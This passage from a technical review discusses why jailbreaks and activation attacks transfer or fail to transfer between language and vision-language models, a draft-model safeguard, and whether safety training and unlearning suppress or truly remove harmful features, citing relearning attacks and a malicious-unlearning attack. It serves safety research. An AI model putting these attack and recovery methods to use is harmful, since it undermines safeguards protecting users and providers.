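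Gupta and colleagues had seen roughly this pattern in image classifiers, and they repeated the activation attacks on eight language models, sorted into three groups by width. They added vectors at the model's input, which need not correspond to any words, instead of changing the text. Vectors that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on the others. They then tried the same attacks on 13 versions of one Llama model with about three billion parameters, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at several points.

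| Models compared | Cosine similarity of activations | CKA | Activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | often transferred |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | mostly failed |

Cosine similarity is the more useful measure. It compares the activation vectors number by number, so it falls when one model is a rotated copy of the other, whereas CKA stays the same. Some independent pairs scored as high on CKA as the fine-tuned versions did, as expected if the models differ mainly by a rotation. But Gupta and colleagues used only 100 prompts, and with so few, two sets of random, unrelated activations with 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.95 on CKA.

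Gupta and colleagues call the condition for activation attacks to transfer "geometric alignment". This condition is stricter than shared feature geometry, because two models can have exactly the same overlaps between features and still use different axes. To transfer, an activation attack needs the axes to match, at least along the directions it uses.

The data fit the rotation account but fall well short of confirming it because, as with the image classifiers, the attacks would also fail to transfer between models with nothing in common. Ruling that out requires input attacks that do transfer between the same models, but for language models Gupta and colleagues relied on a 2023 study of other models. That study found that text jailbreaks developed on an open model raised the harmfulness scores of four commercial models by around 24%. The activation attacks also varied a lot from run to run,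 and Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

Researchers could use a harmless change to test more directly whether two models share structure. They could find a change to one model's activations that makes it answer in French, fit a rotation between the two models' activations on ordinary text, and check whether the rotated change makes the second model answer in French too. If the change worked only after the rotation, the two models would share more structure than the failed attacks suggest.

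### Why image attacks failed to transfer

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and attacks that use images have transferred poorly between them. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, but had little or no effect on almost any other. This was true whether or not the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. Images optimised for eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

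Attacks transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. In one test, the models started with identical weights and one had extra training data. The attack raised the target's score for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Further training on the same data undid most of the effect. After three passes instead of one, the score was about 40% with the attack and 30% without it.

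Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image attacks on language models might fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. There are roughly 10<sup>100</sup> possible texts of the length that automated text attacks typically use, but about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup> possible images of the size they tested, so a search can easily find an image that exploits one model's peculiarities. This can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers also have an enormous number of possible inputs, and attacks on them often transfer.

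Their other clue was the connector, a small network that turns the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. Two models that began with identical parts shared no vulnerability if one model's connector had first been trained separately. Building on this, Gupta and colleagues argue that an image reaches the language model through a connector specific to that model, so an image attack behaves like an attack on the activations. The revised version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, contrasts this with text, which enters through a shared, discrete tokenizer.

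Their measurements give the idea some support. Just after the connector, no two models had similar activations for the same photographs. By the last layer, the activations of models built on the same language model had become very similar. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the change after the connector instead of in the image, it did transfer between models.

Calling an image an activation attack is somewhat inaccurate, since every model receives the same pixels. If two models responded identically to every possible image, any image attack would transfer between them, whatever their connectors did. The failed transfers show that the models respond differently to some images. They may respond similarly to ordinary photographs, on which they were trained, but differently to the strange images that an attack produces. A shared tokenizer can't fully explain why text attacks transfer, because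 jailbreaks also transfer between model families that receive the same text but use different tokenizers.

Text attacks on vision-language models transferred much better. Gupta and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks for two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the target. There was some sign that attacks transferred better to targets with the same underlying language model, while a shared image encoder seemed to make little difference.

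Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. Their failures came from one kind of search on the open models of 2024, so a different search or a newer model design might give a different result.

### Common origins and readable instructions

Shared ancestry could account for much of the transfer between language models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's representations predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, whether a jailbreak will transfer to a model fine-tuned from it. This is compatible with the geometric account, because fine-tuned models inherit their base model's feature geometry. But it leaves open how much of the correlation reported by Angell and colleagues comes from common ancestry. They could help settle this by reporting the correlation for only those pairs whose models come from different families.

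Similar safety training is a more serious alternative explanation. If two developers use similar examples to teach their models to refuse, both models may fail on the kinds of request those examples leave out. Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts so that refusals wouldn't affect the score, but models from one family may well share safety data as well as representations. The result of training a student model on another model's harmless answers counts somewhat against this explanation, since the student saw none of the other model's refusals. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the models had already been through their own safety training, which may have left the same gaps.

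Many jailbreaks are readable text. Developers train chat models to follow instructions and be helpful, and a prompt that exploits this could work on any capable model, however it arranges its features. Some prompts are hard to understand, so a weak model may comply but give a useless answer, which the scoring counts as a failure. The same prompts would then work on two equally capable models. Such models might also represent prompts more similarly, in which case capability would produce at least part of the correlation between similar representations and transfer.

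This explanation works less well for machine-generated nonsense text, which contains no instruction that a person could recognise. When such text transfers, it is better evidence that models share something below the level of ordinary meaning. Analysing the 33 kinds of jailbreak separately would help test this. If representational similarity matters in its own right, it should predict transfer better for nonsense text than for plain requests. Angell said in the talk that nonsense attacks no longer work well on most current models, so the test might need older ones.

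None of these studies measured transfer between the frontier models of 2026. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested are all text-only, and the newest date from 2024. Outsiders also can't compute the similarity score for a closed model, because it requires the model's activations. The tighter correlation among the six largest models is therefore weak evidence about today's systems, which are trained differently and often have separate safeguards around the model.

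### Small models as an early warning

Defenders can also use transfer. A common safeguard is a guard, a separate model that checks for harmful content. A guard that reads only the prompt uses little compute but misses some jailbreaks. For example, Llama Guard 2 detected 71.6% of the prompts that one attack system generated for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model must write the answer first.

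Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, proposed a safeguard in which one or more small models write several draft answers to a prompt, and an existing guard checks the prompt together with the drafts. If the guard classifies them as unsafe, the system refuses before the large model runs. The small models have between 125 million and one billion parameters, so drafting takes little compute.

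The design doesn't need every jailbreak to transfer. Cai and colleagues generated about 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and collected more than four million draft answers from six small ones. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts was distributed differently for malicious and harmless prompts, and the guard can use this difference to help distinguish the two.

| Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading | Average reduction in missed jailbreaks | Standard deviation |
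|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| The prompt and the large model's answer | 17.4% | 44.7% |

Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%, and response time rose by 0.59%. The drafts cut response time by 97% compared with waiting for the 70-billion-parameter model's answer.

The reductions in the second row average 17.4% but vary too much to plausibly all lie between 0% and 100%. Since a reduction can't exceed 100%, some are almost certainly negative, meaning that the draft system missed more jailbreaks than the answer-reading guard in those settings. The large models in the tests, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3, are also well behind the current frontier. A small model may not understand a prompt written for a far more capable one, and its drafts would then give the guard very little useful information.

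The safeguard could work even if the small and large models had quite different representations. Cai and colleagues count a jailbreak as transferred if both models give a harmful answer, even if the small model would have answered the request without the jailbreak. A small model with little safety training is useful to the safeguard because it tends to answer such requests, and its drafts show what the prompt is meant to elicit.

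## Suppressing and removing a feature that shares its direction

A jailbreak works because refusal training left the model able to give the harmful answer. Superposition may explain why that ability remains. If an unwanted feature shares its direction with useful ones, deleting the direction also damages the useful features, and training that protects them will penalise the damage. Blocking the unwanted feature at its readout avoids this damage. Training should therefore tend to suppress the feature rather than remove it, and a later change could bring it back.

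Overlap might also have the opposite effect and make features easier to overwrite, because training that improves other features can disturb any feature that shares their directions. Toy models support parts of both arguments. The outcome depends mainly on which weights training can change and on whether the unwanted feature still occurs in the data.

### Two features on one axis

Suppose features A and B use opposite ends of one axis, as in the two-feature code of Shi and colleagues, so the activation is $h = a_A - a_B$. A's output is $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and B's output is $\text{ReLU}(-h + b)$, where the bias *b* starts at zero. The table compares two ways to silence B.

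| Input | Activation | A's output | B's output | B's output with a bias of −1 | Both outputs with the axis deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the axis sets the activation to zero on every input, so the network loses A along with B. A bias of −1 lowers B's readout from 0.8 to −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. This bias zeroes B's output for every B value up to 1 and doesn't change A's output. But the activation is still −0.8, so resetting the bias to zero restores the readout of 0.8.

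### Deleting one of five directions

In the pentagon network, deleting the direction at 0° means subtracting the part of each activation vector that lies along it. Only the vertical line through the centre remains, and the other four features all end up on it.

| Feature at | Position on the line |
|---|---|
| 72° | 0.951 |
| 144° | 0.588 |
| 216° | −0.588 |
| 288° | −0.951 |

Two features now lie on each side of the centre. At full strength, the feature at 144° produces the same activation as the feature at 72° does at strength 0.618, so no decoder can tell them apart.

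No linear edit of the activations can delete the feature at 0° and leave the features at 72° and 288° unchanged. A linear edit that leaves two directions unchanged also leaves every weighted sum of them unchanged, and the directions at 72° and 288° add up to 0.618 times the direction at 0°. In general, a linear edit can delete a feature and keep a set of others exactly intact only if the deleted feature's direction is not a weighted sum of theirs, but it usually is when features outnumber dimensions.

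However, setting the weights from the 0° input to zero removes that feature from the activations and leaves the directions of the other four unchanged. Overlap therefore means that removing a feature from the shared activations damages other features, but the feature can still be removed through the weights. This may be harder in a deep network than in this toy model, because the weights that write one feature usually help to write others.

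The damage from deleting a direction also depends on how large the overlaps are. A feature whose overlap with the deleted direction is $\rho$ loses a share $\rho^2$ of its squared length. In the pentagon, the two neighbouring features each lose 10% and the other two each lose 65%. If 40,960 features are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the average loss is about 0.02%, so only the few features with large overlaps would be seriously damaged.

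Studies of unlearning report similarly concentrated damage. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that the harm can fall on a small group of retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, and that average accuracy may not reveal it. In language models, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found much more collateral damage to entities whose representations were closely aligned with the unlearned ones, although close alignment alone does not establish superposition.

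### Linear removal in trained networks

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a larger version of the axis example. Their networks compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They gave A and B exactly opposite directions. After ordinary training, they froze the encoder and trained the readouts with an added penalty on the size of B's output.

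The detection score for B is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over 30 networks and includes LEACE, an established method for removing the information that a linear readout could use to detect a feature.

| Change to the network | Detection of B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
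| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| Apply LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Train the readouts to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.020 |

An output that was always zero would have an error of 0.041 on A, so both linear edits left A's output worse than useless.

If the two directions overlap by ρ without lying on the same line, a linear edit can delete B and leave A unchanged. But Samanta and colleagues prove that the edit must then amplify some activation vectors by a factor of at least

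$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 1.05 for an overlap of 0.309, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. No such edit exists when the directions coincide or are opposite. The result covers protecting one other feature, whereas an edit in a real layer would have to protect many.

Suppression left A's error unchanged, but this doesn't show that training favours suppression over removal. The encoder was fixed, so the network could not stop writing B. The penalty on B could not affect the other outputs either, because each output has its own weights. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their design guarantees that B remains in the activations.

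The penalty doesn't require deletion in any case. When B has strength *t*, an output of *y* adds

$$\frac{(y-t)^2}{16} + y^2$$

to the training loss, which is smallest at $y = t/17$. Shrinking B's output to a seventeenth of its size would therefore have been an ideal solution, and it would have left detection at 0.853. Training pushed the output to zero on almost all inputs instead.

### Restoring the bias

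Samanta and colleagues then took 100 networks with opposite directions and gradually returned B's bias to a value saved before suppression, changing nothing else. As the bias rose, the difference between the average output on inputs with B and the average on inputs without it grew.

The axis example shows why. As the bias rises from −1 to 0, the output for B = 0.8 stays at zero until the bias passes −0.8, then climbs to 0.8. A weaker value, B = 0.2, reappears only after the bias passes −0.2. For A = 0.5, B's readout is −0.5 before the bias is added, so B's output stays at zero throughout.

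The table gives the results for the 100 networks. It includes a control in which the researchers kept the suppressed bias but replaced the ReLU with the absolute value.

| B's readout | Detection of B | Squared error, B present | Squared error, B absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

On inputs with B, the absolute value reduces the error almost as much as restoring the bias does, so it would have looked like a recovery in a test that used only those inputs. But the absolute value responds more strongly to A than to B. In the axis example with a bias of −1, the output is 0.2 when B = 0.8 and 1.8 when A = 0.8.

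Restoring the bias recovers B only partially. With a threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, it detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Some of this shortfall existed before suppression, because A at 0.3 produces the same activation as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3. Also restoring B's readout weights brings back the original output exactly. The method relies on a saved bias, but someone with the weights and some labelled inputs could probably find a workable value by trial and error.

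Recovery depended little on A and B having opposite directions. Across 15 angles between them, detection after restoring the bias stayed between 0.810 and 0.817, and it was 0.811 when they were perpendicular. B still overlapped with other features in all these networks, so the comparison doesn't include a case without superposition. Overlap makes deleting the direction harmful, but a suppressed feature can be recoverable without overlap, because a bias could hide and reveal a feature with its own dimension just as easily.

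### When a bias change is not enough

Changing the bias shifts the point at which B's output becomes positive, but it can't change which inputs score higher than others. It therefore fails if suppression has also changed that order. The table compares detection of B in four kinds of network, each with an encoder that stayed fixed during suppression.

| Network | Before | Suppressed | Bias restored |
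|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions set by the researchers | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Directions learned in training | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Opposite directions, extra trainable layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Opposite directions, GELU in place of the ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

Detection typically recovered less in networks that had learned their own directions than in those with imposed directions. In the networks with an extra layer, restoring both the weights and the bias of B's output raised detection only to 0.688, because suppression had changed the layer in between.

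GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that does not cut negative values off at zero. With GELU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left detection almost unchanged. Comparing the tiny outputs still revealed which inputs contained B.

Samanta and colleagues also changed a bias in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, which slightly raised the probability of the suppressed token. Raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the result is not evidence of recovery.

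A test that inserts features from an earlier model does not show that the unlearned model still represented them. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes such a test for image classifiers, which restores a forgotten class's features to their values in the original model. If accuracy on the class returns, the test counts the features as suppressed. The recovery shows that later layers can still use these features, but the restored values came from the original model.

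### How other outputs can wear a feature away

When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the readouts, the networks almost stopped encoding B. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias gave a detection score of only 0.501. The change didn't harm the other outputs, whose average error was 0.0152, compared with 0.0165 when the encoder trained without a penalty on B.

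To find the cause, the researchers started again from 30 networks with suppressed readouts, unfroze the encoder and trained on different parts of the loss. They then tried to detect B from the activations with a linear probe and a more flexible probe built from decision trees.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
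| The other 15 outputs, with B in the data | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs nearly erased B's direction, even though the loss no longer included B's own output. The reason is interference. B occurs independently of the other features, so whatever it adds to their readouts is noise. Samanta and colleagues prove that if *v* is B's direction, including its length, and the other readouts respond to it in a fixed way, their average error is

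$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v$$

Here σ² is the variance of B, *n* is the number of outputs and *H* describes how strongly the other readouts respond to each direction. Gradient descent shrinks any part of *v* that affects those readouts, because it adds to their error, and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

This reverses the argument for suppression, because overlap with useful features now creates pressure to remove B. But the proof assumes that B is independent of the other features and doesn't affect which ReLUs are open. If B often occurred together with a useful feature, B's interference could help predict that feature, and training might keep B.

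Even then, removal was incomplete. The tree probe still scored 0.718. Adding noise at a tenth of the original activations' typical size reduced this to 0.506, whereas the same noise had barely affected detection before suppression. The remaining trace of B was therefore very faint.

### Overlap and forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, make a more general version of the opposing prediction. These networks often forget earlier tasks, and features that share directions with new features should degrade most.

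Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, tested this with artificial data generated from known features. Each task used its own set of features, and the encoder had fewer dimensions than one task had features. The network also rehearsed some examples from earlier tasks. The researchers fed in each feature alone and recorded the activation vector $w_i$. Its length is the feature's strength, and they measured its overlap with the others by

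$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(w_j \cdot \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}\right)^2$$

They then fitted an equation for how fast each feature gained or lost strength, given its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared.

Weak features with a lot of overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features were much more stable, even with high overlap, and features became more stable over time. Sparser features overlapped more but were not necessarily forgotten more. So the prediction was right for weak, recently learned features, but overlap alone did not determine what the network forgot.

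This evidence has some limits. Wasilewski and colleagues measured forgetting as lost strength rather than lost accuracy. The terms in their fitted equation varied between runs, although the main pattern was stable. Their overlap measure also rises when other features get stronger, even if no feature changes direction. Rehearsal also trains the network to keep old features, so forgetting might follow a different pattern without it.

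Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out when a feature should change at all. In their toy model, a new task reads the activations along a direction *w*. One training step of size η then changes the direction of feature *i* by an average of

$$\Delta v_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j (w \cdot v_j)\, c_{ij} - u_i\Big)\, w$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the average product of features *i* and *j* in the new data, and $u_i$ measures how well feature *i* predicts the new answer. If the feature never occurs in the new data, both $c_{ij}$ and $u_i$ are zero, so its direction doesn't move. This matches the networks of Samanta and colleagues in which B was always zero. Their linear probe still got worse, because the other features' directions had moved around B's.

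A feature that occurs in the new data but doesn't help with the new task is at greater risk of being forgotten, because keeping it doesn't lower the training loss. With a single readout, the feature can stop changing once it is perpendicular to *w*. Each additional readout leaves fewer directions in which a feature is protected from change. In experiments by Masip and colleagues, adding readouts and adding layers both increased forgetting of old features.

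Weight decay can weaken even absent features, because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that gets no other updates falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

Masip and colleagues also followed a vision transformer through five two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. They estimated its features with a sparse autoencoder variant that compares several versions of a model. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell mainly as the important features became weaker, while their overlap stayed fairly stable, which suggests that a feature can fade without being crowded out by others. Rebuilding the readouts to match the new directions restored accuracy on only one earlier task. The researchers call these results preliminary. Overlap was also higher in a version where all tasks shared one output layer.

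### When to expect suppression or removal

The table combines the experiments and the theory. The third row is the most tentative, since the experiments on suppression used only independent features.

| Weights that training changes | Unwanted feature in the training data | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Its readout only | Present | Suppression that restoring the readout can undo |
| Encoder and readouts | Present, and only adds noise to useful outputs | Near-removal, with faint traces |
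| Encoder and readouts | Present, and helps useful outputs | Preservation in the activations, even if its own output is silent |
| Encoder and readouts, no weight decay | Absent | Its direction stays, but other features may move closer to it |
| Encoder and readouts, with weight decay | Absent | Gradual fading |

When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at a hundredth of the readouts' learning rate, B's direction kept 81% of its length and a linear probe still scored 0.806. Brief or gentle training may therefore only suppress a feature that longer training would nearly erase.

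## Do suppressed behaviours persist in language models?

Developers usually change a trained language model's behaviour with a short round of further training that keeps its weights close to their original values. In the toy networks, this kind of training left most of an unwanted feature in the activations. Language models also seem to keep much of what such training suppresses, but it is less clear that shared feature directions are the reason.

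### Preference training and toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what happens inside a model that learns to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Their main experiments used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and they added Llama 2 7B for publication.

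Each layer of such a model has thousands of neurons that write to its activations. If *x* is the activation vector that reaches them, together they add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron *i* responds, and the neuron adds the value vector $v_i$ when it does. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe, and found several that made insults and swear words more likely.

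On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors barely changed, with cosine similarities to the originals above 0.99. Small weight changes throughout the model had shifted *x* so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. When they strengthened the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons, the score rose to 0.458.

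Their explanation of this last result, that a longer key vector enlarges the region of activations that triggers the neuron, is not quite right. Multiplying $k_i$ by a positive number doesn't change which activations have a positive inner product with it, only how strongly the neuron responds to them. The edit must therefore have worked mainly by amplifying responses that were still positive after DPO. This makes the return of toxicity weaker evidence that the original behaviour came back, since amplifying toxic neurons enough might make almost any model toxic. The nearly unchanged value vectors are better evidence that the capability was still there.

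Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. In the original model, they set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, first for the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, then for all neurons whose change reduced toxicity.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All helpful changes |
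|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small changes to a huge number of neurons. Slightly more than half of these changes reduce toxicity, and the others increase it. The method in the last column leaves out the changes that increase toxicity, so it is not surprising that it sometimes beats DPO.

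This corrects the account of how DPO works but doesn't undermine the conclusion that DPO suppresses toxicity without removing it. Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

A rough calculation shows how such small changes can be enough. Suppose 4,096 neurons have random value vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, the sizes in one layer of GPT-2 medium. Each vector typically overlaps with the toxicity direction by about 0.025, positively or negatively. If every neuron's activation rises or falls by 0.01, whichever reduces toxicity, the layer's output shifts by about 1.0 along the toxicity direction but typically by only 0.02 along an unrelated one.

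Like an attack, this adds up many small overlaps, but it does so to make the model safer. It doesn't require superposition. The value vectors overlap because there are more neurons than dimensions, so their overlap isn't evidence of how many features the model represents.

### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, not just improve its behaviour. Researchers usually test whether the knowledge is gone with a relearning attack, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and measure how much of its lost accuracy returns.

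*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Zephyr 7B. Accuracy on the forgotten material rebounded most in Zephyr. Two unlearning methods had reduced it almost to chance, and the attack raised it by 27.8 and 26.9 percentage points. On three of the four models, accuracy rebounded most with the methods that looked best before the attack.

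A rebound doesn't always mean the model had kept the knowledge. A third method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get the forgotten material wrong, and it had damaged Zephyr so badly that the model's general accuracy was 26.3%. The attack raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%, so much of the rebound probably came from restoring the model's general ability.

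Unlearned facts can sometimes be recovered with little effort. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) finds that existing methods can recover them without teaching the model anything new, and that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often reveal more than direct ones. A model can therefore still use a fact even if it fails every direct question about it.

Looking inside a model helps a little in predicting how it will recover forgotten knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.35 across models between how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains inside the model and how much of it relearning later restores. Models with more accessible knowledge also tended to need fewer training steps to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. But the accessibility measure was hardly better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return.

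Behaviours in language models are sometimes suppressed without being removed. How much of them remains varies a lot with the model and the method, and none of these measurements shows why.

### More toxic data, easier suppression

If an unwanted feature is hard to suppress because it shares its direction with useful ones, giving it a more separate direction should help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to a model's original training data.

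They started with a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Twelve directions in four dimensions must have an average entanglement of at least 0.43, and the trained networks averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement than the rest. When Li, Chen and colleagues made these features more common, their entanglement fell towards the average, but they still didn't have directions of their own.

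The researchers then trained a series of language models with about one billion parameters each. All the training sets contained the same amount of filtered web text, and some also contained posts from the forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the data. The table shows how toxic each model's output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its prediction error on ordinary text. Steering means moving the activations away from the toxicity direction while the model generates text.

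| Training data | Later intervention | Toxicity | Error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Filtered only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Filtered only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| Filtered only | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |

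Training on toxic data made the model more toxic before any intervention but much less toxic after one. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it increased error by almost the same amount in both models, and it left the model trained on toxic data less than half as toxic as the other. Beyond 10% toxic data, however, steering became less effective again.

Li, Chen and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the language models, they measured how accurately linear probes could detect toxicity. With toxic data, average accuracy rose by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, and more parts of the model became especially good detectors. A probe can improve because the feature's direction overlaps less with others or because the feature is stronger, so these results don't establish that the toxicity feature became less entangled. Shi and colleagues rank a successful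 probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence because it shows only that information is present.

The results also concern how easily developers can suppress toxicity, not how long it stays suppressed. A feature with a clean direction might be just as easy to bring back as one without, since recovery in the toy networks barely depended on the angle between feature directions.

The closest thing to a test of persistence was an automated jailbreak search on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80% of requests for the filtered model and 82% for the model trained with toxic data. Strong steering reduced the success rates to 46% for the filtered model and 38.5% for the other, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

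### Entities with overlapping representations

Superposition also implies that unlearning one thing should damage others that share its direction. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested this in the collateral damage study discussed earlier, using people, companies, medical terms and other entities. They called two entities superposed if their activation vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in at least one layer, after correcting for a few dominant directions that would otherwise make all entities look alike.

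They were concerned about a security risk in which someone could ask a provider to make a model forget harmless entities in order to damage its knowledge of another entity that nobody had asked it to forget. They compared requests made up of overlapping entities with random requests of the same size in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A separate language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Entities in the request | Drop for the target entities | Drop for unrelated entities |
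|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the targets | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

Overlap predicts where the damage occurs. A reviewer would not have suspected most of the pairs, because their names had little in common and their meanings were only moderately similar. The comparison is imperfect because the random requests matched the others in size but not necessarily in how thoroughly the model forgot them.

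It is harder to say whether this is superposition. For one set of pairs, the average similarity between the entities' names was 0.9996 in the layers that showed overlap. The two names are almost indistinguishable at that level, but superposition requires that a decoder can still tell features apart. Before unlearning, the model had good knowledge of both entities, so it must distinguish them in other layers or with the help of context. When the names appeared in questions, their average similarity was only 0.26, still twice that of unrelated pairs.

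#### Repairing the damage

The proposed defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP), adds one step before unlearning and one after, without changing the unlearning method itself. The first step identifies which protected entities overlap with the entities to be unlearned. The second retrains the model on those protected entities while pushing the representations of the unlearned entities away from theirs.

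It also adjusts each training step. Let $g_V$ be the gradient for the protected entities' error and $g_U$ the gradient for the requested entities' error. If the two gradients point partly the same way, a step that restores one group also restores the other, so SAUP uses

$$g_V - \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

For example, if $g_V$ is (1, 1) and $g_U$ is (1, 0), the adjusted gradient is (0, 1), which to a first approximation doesn't affect the requested entities.

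The table averages the scores over three subject areas and two unlearning methods.

| Model | Entities | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protected | 0.841 | 0.421 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requested | 0.809 | 0.401 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated | 0.749 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Protected | 0.888 | 0.647 | 0.805 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Requested | 0.824 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
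| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unrelated | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.684 |

SAUP restored most of the damaged knowledge, but on Llama it also undid about 39% of the unlearning the provider had been asked to do, and 54% in the worst case. Training the model on some entities seems to have revived others with similar representations, even though SAUP was designed to prevent this. It was not a general repair like the one in Zephyr, because scores for unrelated entities hardly changed on Llama.

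This is some of the most direct evidence that shared representations help suppressed knowledge return, but how much they contribute is uncertain. In one test on Llama, the requested entities scored 0.367 with the full defence and 0.450 without the part that separates the representations. Leaving out the part that keeps training the model to forget those entities raised their score more, to 0.533.

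### What retraining would have learned

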